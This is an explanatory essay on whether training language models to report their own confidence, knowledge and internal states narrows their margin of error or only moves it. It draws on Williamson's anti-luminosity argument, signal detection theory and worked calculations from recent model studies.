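# Training language models for accurate self-reports: narrower error margins or moved boundaries

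## What is a self-report, and what does it mean for one to have a margin of error?

A self-report is a language model's statement about its own accuracy, knowledge, behaviour or internal processes. "I am about 70 per cent sure" and "I don't know" are both self-reports. Psychologists have studied introspection in people and animals for more than a century, but researchers have only recently begun to study it in language models, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts. A model's fluency in talking about itself proves little, because it learned from text in which people constantly talk about themselves. Geiping (2026) notes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that a model's reports are hard to separate from mimicry of such text.

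Researchers have begun to train models on self-reports whose truth they can check. They measure what a model does, or how often it is right, and train it to report the result. This training usually raises the share of correct reports. It is less clear whether it shrinks the range of cases in which reports go wrong or moves that range, making reports reliable in some cases and unreliable in others.

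### What a language model computes

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account. The model first converts the text into lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers, and these intermediate values are called activations. The model then computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a token with logit *z* is e^*z* divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

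The model's weights determine how the layers transform the numbers. A model can have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion weights, and developers set them by training. They run the model on existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The weights stay fixed after training, so they determine the model's lasting tendencies, while the activations change with every input and make up the model's state at a particular word.

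Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can take minutes or hours, while the original training took months. To train self-reports, researchers fine-tune the model on questions about itself, paired with true answers. Many of them save computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. While the adapter is switched on, the model uses it in everything it computes.

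A language model ordinarily has no separate component for talking about itself. The same weights that lead it to pick option A over option B also produce the sentence "I would pick A", so training on the report can change the choice. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) note that their training on self-reports slightly shifted the behaviour being reported, an effect called behavioural drift. Geiping points out that drift also complicates the training itself, because a label recorded before a weight update may describe a state that the model no longer has. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping two versions of a model. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained adapters solely to estimate the accuracy of the original model, which stayed frozen. With the adapters on, the network could no longer answer questions.

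### Four kinds of self-report

The simplest kind of self-report to describe is the accuracy estimate. Before a model answers a multiple-choice question, someone asks it how likely it is to get the answer right. Yax and colleagues take the true value to be the probability the model then gives the correct option. If that probability is 0.7, an estimate of 70 per cent is exactly right and an estimate of 90 per cent is 20 percentage points too high. A single answer can't show whether the estimate was accurate, because a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right will sometimes be wrong.

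A model abstains when it declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, use questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", with four names to choose from and a fifth option for declining. Choosing the fifth option amounts to reporting "I don't know". That report is true if the model would not reliably pick the right name when forced to choose. Blind guessing among four names succeeds a quarter of the time, so applying this test requires deciding how often a model must be right before its success counts as knowledge.

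In a self-prediction, the model reports what it would do on a given input or in a kind of situation. In one example, Binder and colleagues ask a model to suppose it had to complete the words "Early in 1931, the", and to name the second character of its output. To check the answer, they run the model on those words in a separate conversation. The model continues with "Kingdom of Nejd", so "i" is correct. They ask for a property of the output because a model could reproduce the output itself by ignoring the rest of the question and completing the words.

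Reports of internal states are the most varied kind. Some have answers that anyone with access to the computation can look up. Geiping, for example, picks out a word such as "cat" from earlier in the conversation and asks the model what probability it had assigned to the token that followed. For other reports, researchers have to estimate the truth. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ask a model how much importance it gives to features such as ceiling height when it chooses between two flats. The network doesn't store this importance as a labelled number, so they infer it statistically from many of the model's choices and compare it with the report. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examine a harder case, a request to rate "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". They compare the rating with a pattern in the activations that separates happy from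 sad responses, but a sceptic can always doubt that the pattern is happiness.

How often a model's self-reports are right is a separate question from whether it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its inputs and past behaviour lacks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, without inspecting its own workings, merely because its developers trained it to say so.

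### Sharp answers to graded facts

Suppose a model must choose between options A and B, and software always outputs the option to which the model gives the higher probability. If the model gives A a probability of 0.52 on one question and 0.98 on another, it "chooses A" both times, and a record of its answers would not show the difference.

The difference appears when something disturbs the computation. With two options, A's lead over B in logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is about 0.08 on the first question and 3.89 on the second. Suppose a small change in the input reduces A's lead by 0.1. On the first question, the probability of A falls from 0.52 to about 0.495, and the answer becomes B. On the second, it falls from 0.98 to about 0.978, and the answer stays the same.

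Disturbances of this size are common. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents from French questions and added typing errors, and correct answers became wrong most often where the top two options had been close. Even identical text can give different results, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on factors such as how many other requests the machine is handling. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, rounding changed 62 of 32,640 predicted tokens. The leading token was ahead by less than 0.05 in all 62 cases, but in only 4.3 per cent of predictions overall. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed the number format instead and also found that the outcome depended mainly on the size of the lead relative to the disturbance.

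When the model is asked to predict its choice, "I would choose A" is true on both questions, but a typing error could have made it false on the first. The report could also be wrong even if the choice stays the same, because it rests on internal evidence about the choice that may be inexact. If that evidence understates the probability of A by 0.05, the model will wrongly predict B on the first question but still correctly predict A on the second.

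The boundary is the point on a graded scale at which the reported fact stops being true. In this example it is 0.5. The unreliable zone is the range of cases around the boundary in which measured self-reports are often wrong. Researchers must choose a threshold for "often", such as more than one report in ten, and use the same threshold before and after training. The zone is the empirical counterpart of what the philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a margin for error in an argument about the limits of self-knowledge. Within that distance of the boundary, even a true report could too easily have been false to count as knowledge. The prediction "A" at 0.52 may be such a report, since it is correct but only 0.02 from the boundary.

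Most of the facts in self-reports are graded in this way. Knowledge gives way gradually to ignorance as the chance of a right answer falls, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses the name "grey zone" for the region where a model's internal representations of what it knows and what it does not know are hard to separate. Some internal facts look all-or-nothing but depend on graded quantities. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. There is one correct answer to which expert scored highest, but the top two scores may have been almost equal. An accuracy estimate is a number, and it has a boundary only when someone sets a threshold, for example by acting on every answer with an estimate above 0.8. A few facts, such as whether a model is a transformer, have no grey area, and a typing error will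 not change them.

The report cut-off is the strength of internal evidence at which the model switches from one report to the other. Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention in two stages: the model forms a confidence signal, then compares it with a threshold. They locate the threshold at the confidence level where the model is as likely to decline as to answer. The cut-off can differ from the boundary. Suppose that "knowing" means being right more often than not, and that a developer instructs the model to decline whenever its confidence is below 0.8. If its confidence is accurate, the model will decline many questions that it knows the answer to by that definition. The instruction changes when the model declines without giving it any more information about itself.

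### A thinner zone or a moved one

Suppose a thousand factual questions are ordered from the most familiar to the most obscure, and a model knows the answers to only the first 500. The boundary of its knowledge is then at question 500. (Real questions do not line up so neatly.) When someone asks whether it knows an answer, its reports are reliable up to question 400 and again from question 600. In the unreliable zone between, which is 200 questions wide, it often claims to know answers it doesn't know or denies knowing answers it does.

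Suppose that after fine-tuning the unreliable zone runs only from 460 to 540. The zone has narrowed but the boundary hasn't moved, and the model's reports are now reliable much closer to it.

In the other picture, called relocation, the zone is still 200 questions wide but lies somewhere else. This can happen in two ways. Fine-tuning may change what the model can answer, moving the boundary to question 650 and the zone to questions 550 to 750. Or the boundary may stay at 500 while the cut-off moves, so that the model switches to "I don't know" around question 400 instead of 500. Its reports then go wrong between about 300 and 500, and the errors are now all denials of knowledge that it has. A test that counts only false claims to knowledge would show a large improvement.

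Position and width are separate quantities, so both can change in the same training run. For example, the boundary might move to 650 while the zone shrinks to 80 questions. Fewer errors don't prove that the zone narrowed, because training can also push cases away from the boundary. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned models to prefer their leading token by a wider gap, and rounding then changed about a third fewer tokens. The remaining changes occurred at the same small gaps as before. Telling these possibilities apart requires a formal model of the zone, with one number for its position and another for its width.

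The answer matters to anyone who uses trained self-reports to decide what to check. A clinic, for example, might send a question to a doctor whenever its model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues observe that a low-confidence answer to a medical question usually does more harm than a refusal. The clinic can safely check less if training has narrowed the zone. But if training has moved it, staff may double-check cases where the model used to go wrong and miss errors in cases they had learned to trust.

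Errors in reports of internal states create a different risk. Plunkett and colleagues hope that asking models about their decisions will help people understand and control the models, and developers already ask their models for numeric ratings when assessing their welfare. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking such a question shifts the state being rated. A clinic can eventually compare its model's answers with the medical facts, but a welfare assessor has no independent record of how the model was doing and could easily miss that the unreliable zone had moved.

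## What does the argument against luminosity predict about training?

In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues against the old idea that we cannot miss some facts about ourselves, such as being in pain or feeling cold, if we attend to them. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is always in a position to know that they are, which means that they will know it if they do what they can to settle the question. Williamson accepts that people know a great deal about themselves, but he claims that "almost nothing is inherently accessible" to knowledge, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Knowledge and Its Limits* words it for discussion.

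Even if some margin for error is unavoidable, Williamson's argument does not imply that training can only move it.

### The morning that warms by tiny steps

A person wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning they concentrate on whether they feel cold. Six hours contain 21.6 million milliseconds, and the change from one millisecond to the next is far too small to notice. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, reduces the argument to four claims that cannot all be true:

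1. If the person feels cold at one moment, they know at that moment that they feel cold.
2. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later.
3. They feel cold at dawn.
4. They do not feel cold at noon.

The person feels cold at dawn (claim 3), so they know it (claim 1). They therefore feel cold a millisecond later (claim 2), and they know that too (claim 1). Repeating these steps 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that they feel cold at noon, which contradicts claim 4. Claims 3 and 4 are part of the story, so either claim 1 (luminosity) or claim 2 (the margin premise) must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

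The case for the margin premise is that knowledge has to be reliable. Suppose the person knows at some moment that they feel cold. A millisecond later they are almost as confident of it, on almost the same basis. If they had stopped feeling cold by then, the later confidence would be misplaced, and the earlier confidence would have been right only by luck. *Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) illustrates this with a lottery ticket. Someone who decides out of pure pessimism that their ticket will lose does not know that it will, even if it does, because the balls could easily have bounced differently. Philosophers call this requirement safety, meaning that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

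The argument's margin premise is weaker than the premise of the ancient paradox of the heap, which the argument resembles. The paradox assumes that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and concludes that a single grain is a heap. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) points out that the margin premise applies only to someone who *knows* that they feel cold, so its instances form a chain only when luminosity is added. The argument also doesn't depend on "cold" being vague. Srinivasan imagines a condition with an exact border, such as having at least 100 units of some sensation. A person with exactly 100 units is in the condition, but a nearly identical experience with slightly fewer units would put them outside it.

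The same steps apply to a language model's report "I would choose A". An experimenter can edit a question in tiny steps so that the model's probability of choosing A falls from 0.98 to 0.02. When the probability passes 0.5, the choice becomes B. If the model always knew when it would choose A, and if knowing this required that it would still choose A after the next edit, it would still choose A at the end.

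### Can a report follow the facts exactly?

Critics have mostly attacked the margin premise. Berker points out that safety rules out only false *belief* in similar cases. Suppose the person stops believing that they feel cold in the same millisecond that they stop feeling cold. They then never falsely believe that they feel cold, so their last belief that they do may be safe, even though they do not feel cold a millisecond later. Williamson could block this by assuming that a belief always lasts into the next millisecond. But that assumption is a heap premise, because it would leave the person still believing at noon that they feel cold.

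Srinivasan replies with the weaker, empirical assumption that when creatures like us believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks "that's a lot of marbles" about a jar of 1,000 would be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So even if the belief about feeling cold stopped at the right moment, it could easily have lasted a little longer, which is enough to make it unsafe.

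Researchers can measure this disposition in a language model. Suppose the software samples each token according to its probability. If the model gives the report "I would choose A" a probability of 0.60 just before its choice changes away from A, it may well give that report a probability of 0.59 just after, and it will then make a false report in about 59 of every 100 runs. Whether the probabilities change this gradually is an empirical question. Most operations in a network's layers are continuous, so small changes in the inputs usually cause small changes in the outputs, although a router that switches between experts can cause a jump.

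Berker's deeper objection is that a feeling and the belief about it may be connected by their nature, which philosophers call a constitutive link. Perhaps a person who has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold believes they feel cold only if they do. Then there is no similar case with a false belief, and Srinivasan's disposition does not exist. Berker doesn't try to prove that this link exists, but objects that Williamson assumes it doesn't, which defenders of luminosity would never grant. These defenders think it would be no accident if someone's belief about their own feelings changed at exactly the right moment, whereas it would be a fluke for a belief about the temperature outdoors.

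Weatherson describes one way this could work. A single brain state might be both the feeling of cold and the belief that one feels cold. The belief would then end when the feeling did, so it could never be false. Weatherson thinks few states could be like this. Knowing where to buy the best Guinness, for example, does not partly consist of believing that one knows this, and Weatherson accepts Williamson's argument for states of that kind.

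That concession matters for accuracy estimates and abstention, because both report what a model knows. Whether a model can name the winner of the Rosenblatt Award depends partly on who won it, which no link inside the model can determine. The constitutive objection therefore doesn't exempt these reports from the margin.

Self-predictions are less clear-cut. A model that answers a question with "I choose A" cannot be wrong, because saying so is the choice. But in tests of self-prediction, the report and the behaviour come from separate conversations, so they can differ even if they share much of their computation. Reports of internal states are the least settled case. If a model's "happiness" were simply its tendency to report happiness, the reports would have no margin for error. But then, as Srinivasan remarks of feeling cold, there would be no underlying state for them to track, so training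 could not make them more accurate.

### The margin in numbers

Williamson's conclusion is easier to apply to training if the cases lie along a line. Let *x* measure how far a case is from the boundary, so that condition C holds when *x* is above 0 and fails otherwise. For "I would choose A", *x* could be A's lead over B in logits. The margin-for-error principle is then:

One knows at *x* that C holds only if C holds at every case within δ of *x*.

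Suppose the size of the margin, δ (delta), is 0.5. C holds at *x* = 0.3 but fails at *x* = −0.1, which is within 0.5 of 0.3, so at 0.3 one does not know that C holds. One can know that C holds only when *x* is above 0.5.

Knowing that C holds is itself a condition, so the principle applies to it as well. Assume that the margin is the only obstacle to knowledge, so that one knows C wherever *x* is above 0.5. To know *that one knows* C, one must know C at every case within 0.5 of *x*, which requires *x* to be above 1.0. The next level, knowing that one knows that one knows, starts at 1.5. Each level starts one δ further out:

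| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C holds above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One knows that C holds above | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| One knows that one knows above | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The next level starts above | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Between 0.5 and 1.0 in the first column, one knows that C holds without knowing that one knows it. This contradicts the KK principle, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Williamson reached this result before the argument against luminosity. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls that in 1992 he used the limits of our powers of discrimination to defend a margin principle, and only later noticed that the reasoning extended to a very wide range of conditions.

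A model with three positions in a row shows the logic. At each position, one can't rule out being at a neighbouring one. Condition C holds at positions 1 and 2 but not at 3. One knows C only at position 1, because at position 2 one can't rule out being at 3. But at position 1 one can't rule out being at 2, where one does not know C, so one never knows that one knows C. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) adds probabilities to this model. If the three positions are equally likely at the start, then at position 1 the probability, on one's evidence, that one knows C is only one half. Replacing position 2 with 99 indistinguishable copies lowers this probability to 1 in 100, although one still knows C at position 1.

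Some critics of the argument about feeling cold accept this part. *Anti-luminosity* rejects that argument but offers its own counterexample to the KK principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* also gives a reason to doubt the principle, which is that each further level of knowledge seems to require a better epistemic position. If so, a trained model's report "I know the answer" could be reliable on questions where its report "you can rely on me when I say that I know" is not.

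### How small can the margin become?

The contradiction in the story of the morning requires a margin only as wide as one millisecond of warming. If a person became twice as good at noticing their own temperature, Williamson could divide the morning into half-milliseconds and run the argument again. The argument requires only that δ be above zero, because the morning can then be divided into steps small enough to produce the contradiction.

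The argument allows training to narrow the error margin without limit. A training method that halved δ ten times would reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.0005, and every premise could still be true. The argument rules out only complete removal of the margin, and only for subjects whose dispositions change gradually. Srinivasan grants that a creature whose confidence jumped at exactly the right point could have luminous states.

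The table uses the same δ everywhere, as Williamson does in a well-known model of someone reading an unmarked clock. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that this model requires non-standard assumptions about what looks like ordinary observational error. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019), in *Uncertainty About Evidence*, let the margin vary. In their version, someone glances at a clock and sees that the minute hand is somewhere in the right-hand half. If the hand is at *c* minutes, the glance leaves open every position between *c*/2 and *c*/2 + 15. With the hand at 15, the range is 7.5 to 22.5, so the evidence rules out 6 but not 8. If the hand were at 8, the range would be 4 to 19, which includes 6. With the hand at 15, the evidence therefore rules out 6 without establishing that it does so.

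In this model of the clock, the range always extends below the hand's true position, but by less as the hand nears the edge of the right half. With the hand at 2 minutes, the range starts at 1, and with the hand at 0.2, it starts at 0.1. The range never crosses zero, so the evidence always establishes that the hand is in the right half. A condition can therefore be luminous even if the margin is above zero everywhere, provided that the margin shrinks to nothing as the boundary approaches. Williamson's argument requires δ to stay above some fixed size close to the boundary. A trained language model could escape this argument only if its internal evidence became sharper without limit in the closest cases. Rounding errors alone make that unlikely, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that rounding could change a token whenever its lead was small enough.

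Bjorndahl and Özgün also consider a person who does not know how precise their own eyesight is. They add a number μ that sets the width of the range at 30μ minutes. With the hand at 15, a μ of 0.3 gives a range from 10.5 to 19.5, which rules out 10, while a μ of 0.4 gives 9 to 21, which does not. The glance itself provides no information about μ. Similarly, training could make a model's self-reports more precise without making the model any better at judging how precise they are. Someone would have to measure the improvement from outside. (Bjorndahl and Özgün reserve the word "knowledge" for what follows however precise the evidence turns out to be, and for knowledge in that sense the KK principle holds.)

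Some facts have no error margin for training to narrow. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's reasoning fails where a value is the same in all close cases, as with a model's basic design. The argument against luminosity also suggests that an operator can make reports safer without training by correcting spelling before the text reaches the model. This reduces the number of ways the model's choice could easily have been different.

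### What relocation would require

Williamson's argument does not imply that any change to an unreliable zone must leave its width the same. That conclusion needs further premises, most of them empirical.

One such premise is that training changes the state being reported, which moves the boundary. Another is that training moves the report cut-off without improving the internal evidence behind the report. Only experiments can show whether a particular training method does either.

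Even then, the zone could narrow as it moved. Training would generally move the zone without narrowing it only if something kept the width fixed, so that a model lost as much precision elsewhere as it gained around one boundary. That could be true of a particular training method, for instance one that uses a small adapter with limited capacity. But it is a claim about that method, and a philosophical argument about knowledge gives no reason to believe it.

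Relocation can also happen, less obviously, at the higher levels of knowledge. Once a model has learned to report what it knows, people can ask how far to trust those reports, and the margin principle implies that this question has its own margin as long as δ is above zero. If a single δ applies at every level, as in the table, halving it halves the margin at every level. The outcome changes if the levels have different margins. Suppose training reduces the first margin from 0.5 to 0.25 while the margin for knowing that one knows stays at 0.5. Knowledge of C now starts at 0.25, and knowledge of that knowledge starts at 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Before training, one knew without knowing that one knew between 0.5 and 1.0, and afterwards this happens between 0.25 and 0.75. This range is still 0.5 wide but has moved towards the boundary, even though the model's ordinary self-reports have improved.

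Whether training leaves the second margin unchanged in this way is an empirical question. A clinic might find that its model has become better at recognising which medical questions it can answer, but no better at recognising when it has wrongly said "I know".

### From knowledge to error rates

Much of the reasoning works without the concept of knowledge, which is useful because experiments on language models measure how often reports are wrong, and many people doubt that a language model knows anything. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) roughly replaces Williamson's "knows" with "reports". Suppose an observer estimates people's heights with an error of up to 2 centimetres, and "tall" means at least 180. The observer reports that someone is tall only when the estimate rules out a height below 180, which means an estimate of at least 182. A person is then certain to be reported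 as tall only from 184 centimetres upwards. Between 180 and 184, the report depends on the error in the estimate. In general, if the error can be as large as α/2, reports become certain at a distance α above the threshold. Williamson's model of clear and unclear cases, with a margin of α, gives the same point.

If the observer instead uses a bolder rule and reports "tall" whenever the estimate is at least 180, the uncertain band runs from 178 to 182. It is still 4 centimetres wide, but it now includes people who are not tall. With a better instrument, whose error is at most 1 centimetre, the band is 2 centimetres wide under either rule. The band's width therefore depends on the precision of the estimate, and its position on the reporting rule.

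Halpern rejects some of what Williamson says about knowledge, but this doesn't remove the uncertain band. In one example, a robot measures the sugar in a cup of coffee with a sensor that counts in tens and may be off by up to 4 grains. With 16 grains in the cup, the sensor may read 2. Since 15 grains could never produce that reading, the robot can rule out 15, even though it is only one grain away from the true number. Whether neighbouring cases are distinguishable thus depends on how the sensor works. Whenever Halpern's agents report something, they also report that they report it, so the counterpart of the KK principle holds for them.

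An argument about error rates gives a similar result for any model that must report either "C" or "not C". Suppose the share of cases in which it reports "C" changes with distance from the boundary without jumping. If the model reports "C" in 70 per cent of cases just inside the boundary, it is wrong in 30 per cent of them. It will also report "C" in about 70 per cent of cases just outside, where that report is false. The two error rates add up to about 100 per cent, so at least one must be around half or more. If "often wrong" means wrong more than one time in ten, the model will therefore be unreliable in some zone near the boundary. But the share could fall very steeply without jumping, so the zone could be arbitrarily narrow.

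Moving the cut-off only shifts errors from one side of the boundary to the other. A cautious model might report "C" in 5 per cent of cases near the boundary, which makes it wrong 5 per cent of the time just outside and 95 per cent just inside. Allowing it to answer "I can't say" would let it avoid many of these errors. But as Halpern notes, this raises a new question about where an agent should start giving that answer.

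According to Srinivasan's reply to the constitutive objection, beliefs that are never wrong can still fall short of knowledge. Following Williamson, Srinivasan argues that safety should rule out nearby *almost*-belief in something false as well as nearby false belief. In one example, Henrietta watches a full glass drain and judges whether it is at least half empty. She counts as believing it when her confidence reaches 80 per cent, which happens exactly when it becomes true, so her beliefs are never wrong. Yet when the glass is 49 per cent empty, she is already 79 per cent confident of something false. Srinivasan concludes that she does not yet know that the glass is half empty at the moment it becomes so. Berker thinks this standard is too strict, because we would happily rely on a warning light that turns red above a certain temperature, even though no real light changes colour instantaneously.

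An experimenter can measure Henrietta's reports without settling that dispute, and they would score as perfect if she reported only what she believed. On Srinivasan's view, she would still have a margin for error, so the lack of an unreliable zone wouldn't show that there was no margin. Finding an unreliable zone just outside the boundary is good evidence of a margin, because if a model often reports "C" falsely there, its true reports of "C" just inside could easily have been false too.

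Many users may not need a model's self-reports to amount to knowledge. Berker points out that a justified belief can be false, as when someone believes that a book is on their desk at home, unaware that a burglar has taken it. Williamson's argument has no counterpart for justified belief, because justification does not require safety. Training might therefore give a model good grounds for every report it makes, even if no training could give it luminous states. Some of those reports would be wrong, and finding out how many, and in which cases, would require measurement.

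## How can a measurement tell a narrower margin from a moved boundary?

A small calculation shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Let *x* be the quantity that determines whether a self-report is true, such as option A's lead over option B, and suppose the language model reports whether *x* is above 0. Across the test cases, *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. The model's only evidence about *x* is internal and equals *x* plus random noise with a spread of σ (sigma). The model reports "yes" when this evidence is above 0 and "no" otherwise.

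The error rate is then arctan(σ)/π. This follows from plotting each case as a point, with *x* on the horizontal axis and the noise, divided by σ, on the vertical axis. The two values are independent and follow the same bell curve, so the points scatter equally in every direction from the centre. A report is false only if the noise is larger than *x* and has the opposite sign. These false reports fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ). If σ is 0.5, each wedge measures 26.6 degrees, and together they cover 53.1 of the 360 degrees, or 14.8 per cent.

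Most of these errors lie near the boundary. The report is wrong 42 per cent of the time at *x* = 0.1, but 2 per cent at *x* = 1. If "often wrong" means wrong more than one time in ten, the unreliable zone runs from −0.64 to 0.64.

### Five changes that training could make

Training would narrow the error margin if it halved the noise, to 0.25. The error rate would then fall to 7.8 per cent and the zone would shrink to half its width.

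Suppose instead that the noise stays at 0.5 but the spread of the states doubles to 2. The error rate depends only on the ratio of noise to spread, so it again falls to 7.8 per cent. But the language model's readings of its own state are no more accurate than before. The zone is just as wide but contains 25 per cent of the cases instead of 48. Fine-tuning can have this effect by making a model more decisive, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did when they widened the top token's lead. A tester can also cause it by accident, by using fewer borderline questions after training than before.

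Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe it as variation in a test's performance between the groups of people who take it. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, demonstrated it with 856 blood samples. They checked several antibody tests against a measurement of how well each sample neutralised the coronavirus. When they left out the 241 samples with middling values, one test detected nearly 10 percentage points more of the positive samples, although the test was unchanged.

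Training might also raise the report cut-off, so that the language model outputs "yes" only when its evidence is above 0.5. False "yes" reports fall from 7.4 to 1.6 per cent of all cases, while false "no" reports rise from 7.4 to 18.9 per cent. Someone who checked only the "yes" reports would see an improvement, because 95 per cent of them are now true, up from 85 per cent.

The remaining two changes move the boundary. Suppose training changes the language model's behaviour so that the fact now holds only when *x* is above 0.3. If the model's reports have no noise but still follow the old boundary, they are wrong whenever *x* is between 0 and 0.3, which is 11.8 per cent of cases. If the boundary and the cut-off both move to 0.3 and the noise stays at 0.5, the error rate is 14.2 per cent, slightly below the original 14.8 only because fewer cases lie near 0.3 than near 0.

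| | All errors | False "yes" | False "no" | Unreliable zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 7.4% | 7.4% | −0.64 to 0.64 |
| Noise halved | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| Spread of states doubled | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | −0.64 to 0.64 |
| Cut-off raised to 0.5 | 20.4% | 1.6% | 18.9% | −0.14 to 1.14 |
| Boundary at 0.3, noiseless reports follow 0 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 0% | 0 to 0.3 |
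| Boundary and cut-off both at 0.3 | 14.2% | 7.7% | 6.5% | −0.34 to 0.94 |

(Percentages are shares of all cases, each rounded separately.)

Ranking these outcomes by error rate would be misleading. Reports that follow an outdated boundary would rank above the reports from before training, and halving the noise would rank the same as doubling the spread. Raising the cut-off increases the error rate here only because the cut-off started where the rate was lowest. A language model that started with its cut-off at 0.5 could reduce its errors from 20.4 to 14.8 per cent by lowering the cut-off to 0, but the zone would still be 1.28 wide.

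### Sensitivity and criterion

If a test records only whether the fact held and whether the model said "yes", signal detection theory can separate some of these changes. Perception researchers use it to study how people decide whether a faint stimulus is present. An observer's sensitivity is how well their evidence distinguishes the stimulus being present from its being absent. Their criterion is how much evidence they require before saying "yes", and it corresponds to the report cut-off. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual account, in which observers can adjust the criterion to suit the rewards for correct detections and the penalties for false alarms.

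The standard formulas use the hit rate H (the share of true cases that get a "yes") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of false cases that get a "yes").

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Before training, H is 0.852 and F is 0.148, which gives a d′ of 2.09 and a c of 0. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 changes H to 0.623 and F to 0.032. The criterion rises to 0.77, while d′ hardly changes, at 2.17. (It changes at all only because the formulas assume a bell curve of evidence for each group, and cutting one bell curve at 0 does not produce two.)

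*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of when language models should call an external tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when questions that needed the tool and questions that didn't were weighted equally. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most questions, including many that did not need it. They were about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart but erred in opposite directions, so they needed opposite corrections.

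But d′ can rise either because the error margin narrowed or because the states are more spread out. Halving the noise raises d′ to 2.84, and so does doubling the spread. To tell these apart, a tester has to know how far each case is from the boundary.

### Threshold and slope

With a graded scale, a tester can plot the share of "yes" reports at each value of *x* to get what psychologists call a psychometric curve. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes its usual parameters. The threshold is the value of *x* at which the share reaches a chosen level, usually 50 per cent. A scale parameter sets how steeply the curve rises around the threshold. The guess rate and the lapse rate account for errors that persist far from it.

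In the calculation above, the threshold is the report cut-off and the scale parameter is σ. The curve rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 1.28 when σ is 0.5, and over 0.64 when σ is 0.25. Raising the cut-off shifts the curve sideways without making it steeper. Doubling the spread of the states does not change the curve, because it affects only how many cases fall at each point.

Errors far from the threshold need separate analysis. Suppose a language model misunderstands 4 per cent of the clearest questions at each end of the scale. Its unreliable zone would then run from −0.76 to 0.76 instead of from −0.64 to 0.64. Training that corrected the misunderstandings would shrink the zone without giving the model better evidence about close cases.

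Dong and colleagues applied this method to 44 language models. Their questions are about tools, not the models themselves, but they have a scale that the experimenters compute by rule, which tests of self-reports usually lack. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. For example, a very dry room has a state of −2, and the goal is 0. A humidifier that adds 2 brings the room to 0, so it scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes the room to −5, 3 steps further from the goal, so it scores −3. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above 0, and this boundary is the same for every model.

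They then trained four of the models in two ways. One method shifted a model's activations towards "yes" and trained a copy to imitate the shifted version. In Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the threshold from 1.88 to 0.86, while the slope barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. Accuracy on new questions rose from 65 to 70 per cent, only because the model had been too reluctant to say "yes". The other method trained the original model on the correct answers. Its slope rose to 1.22, its threshold fell to 0.18 and its accuracy reached 83 per cent, so both sensitivity and criterion changed.

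The steeper slope is weaker evidence of a narrower error margin than it seems. Before this training, no model said "yes" reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1, and the typical model accepted only about half of the helpful actions, however helpful they were. Because the errors were not concentrated near the boundary, the steeper slope may reflect fewer errors at every distance from it. The gain in sensitivity also did not carry over to other tests, where training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

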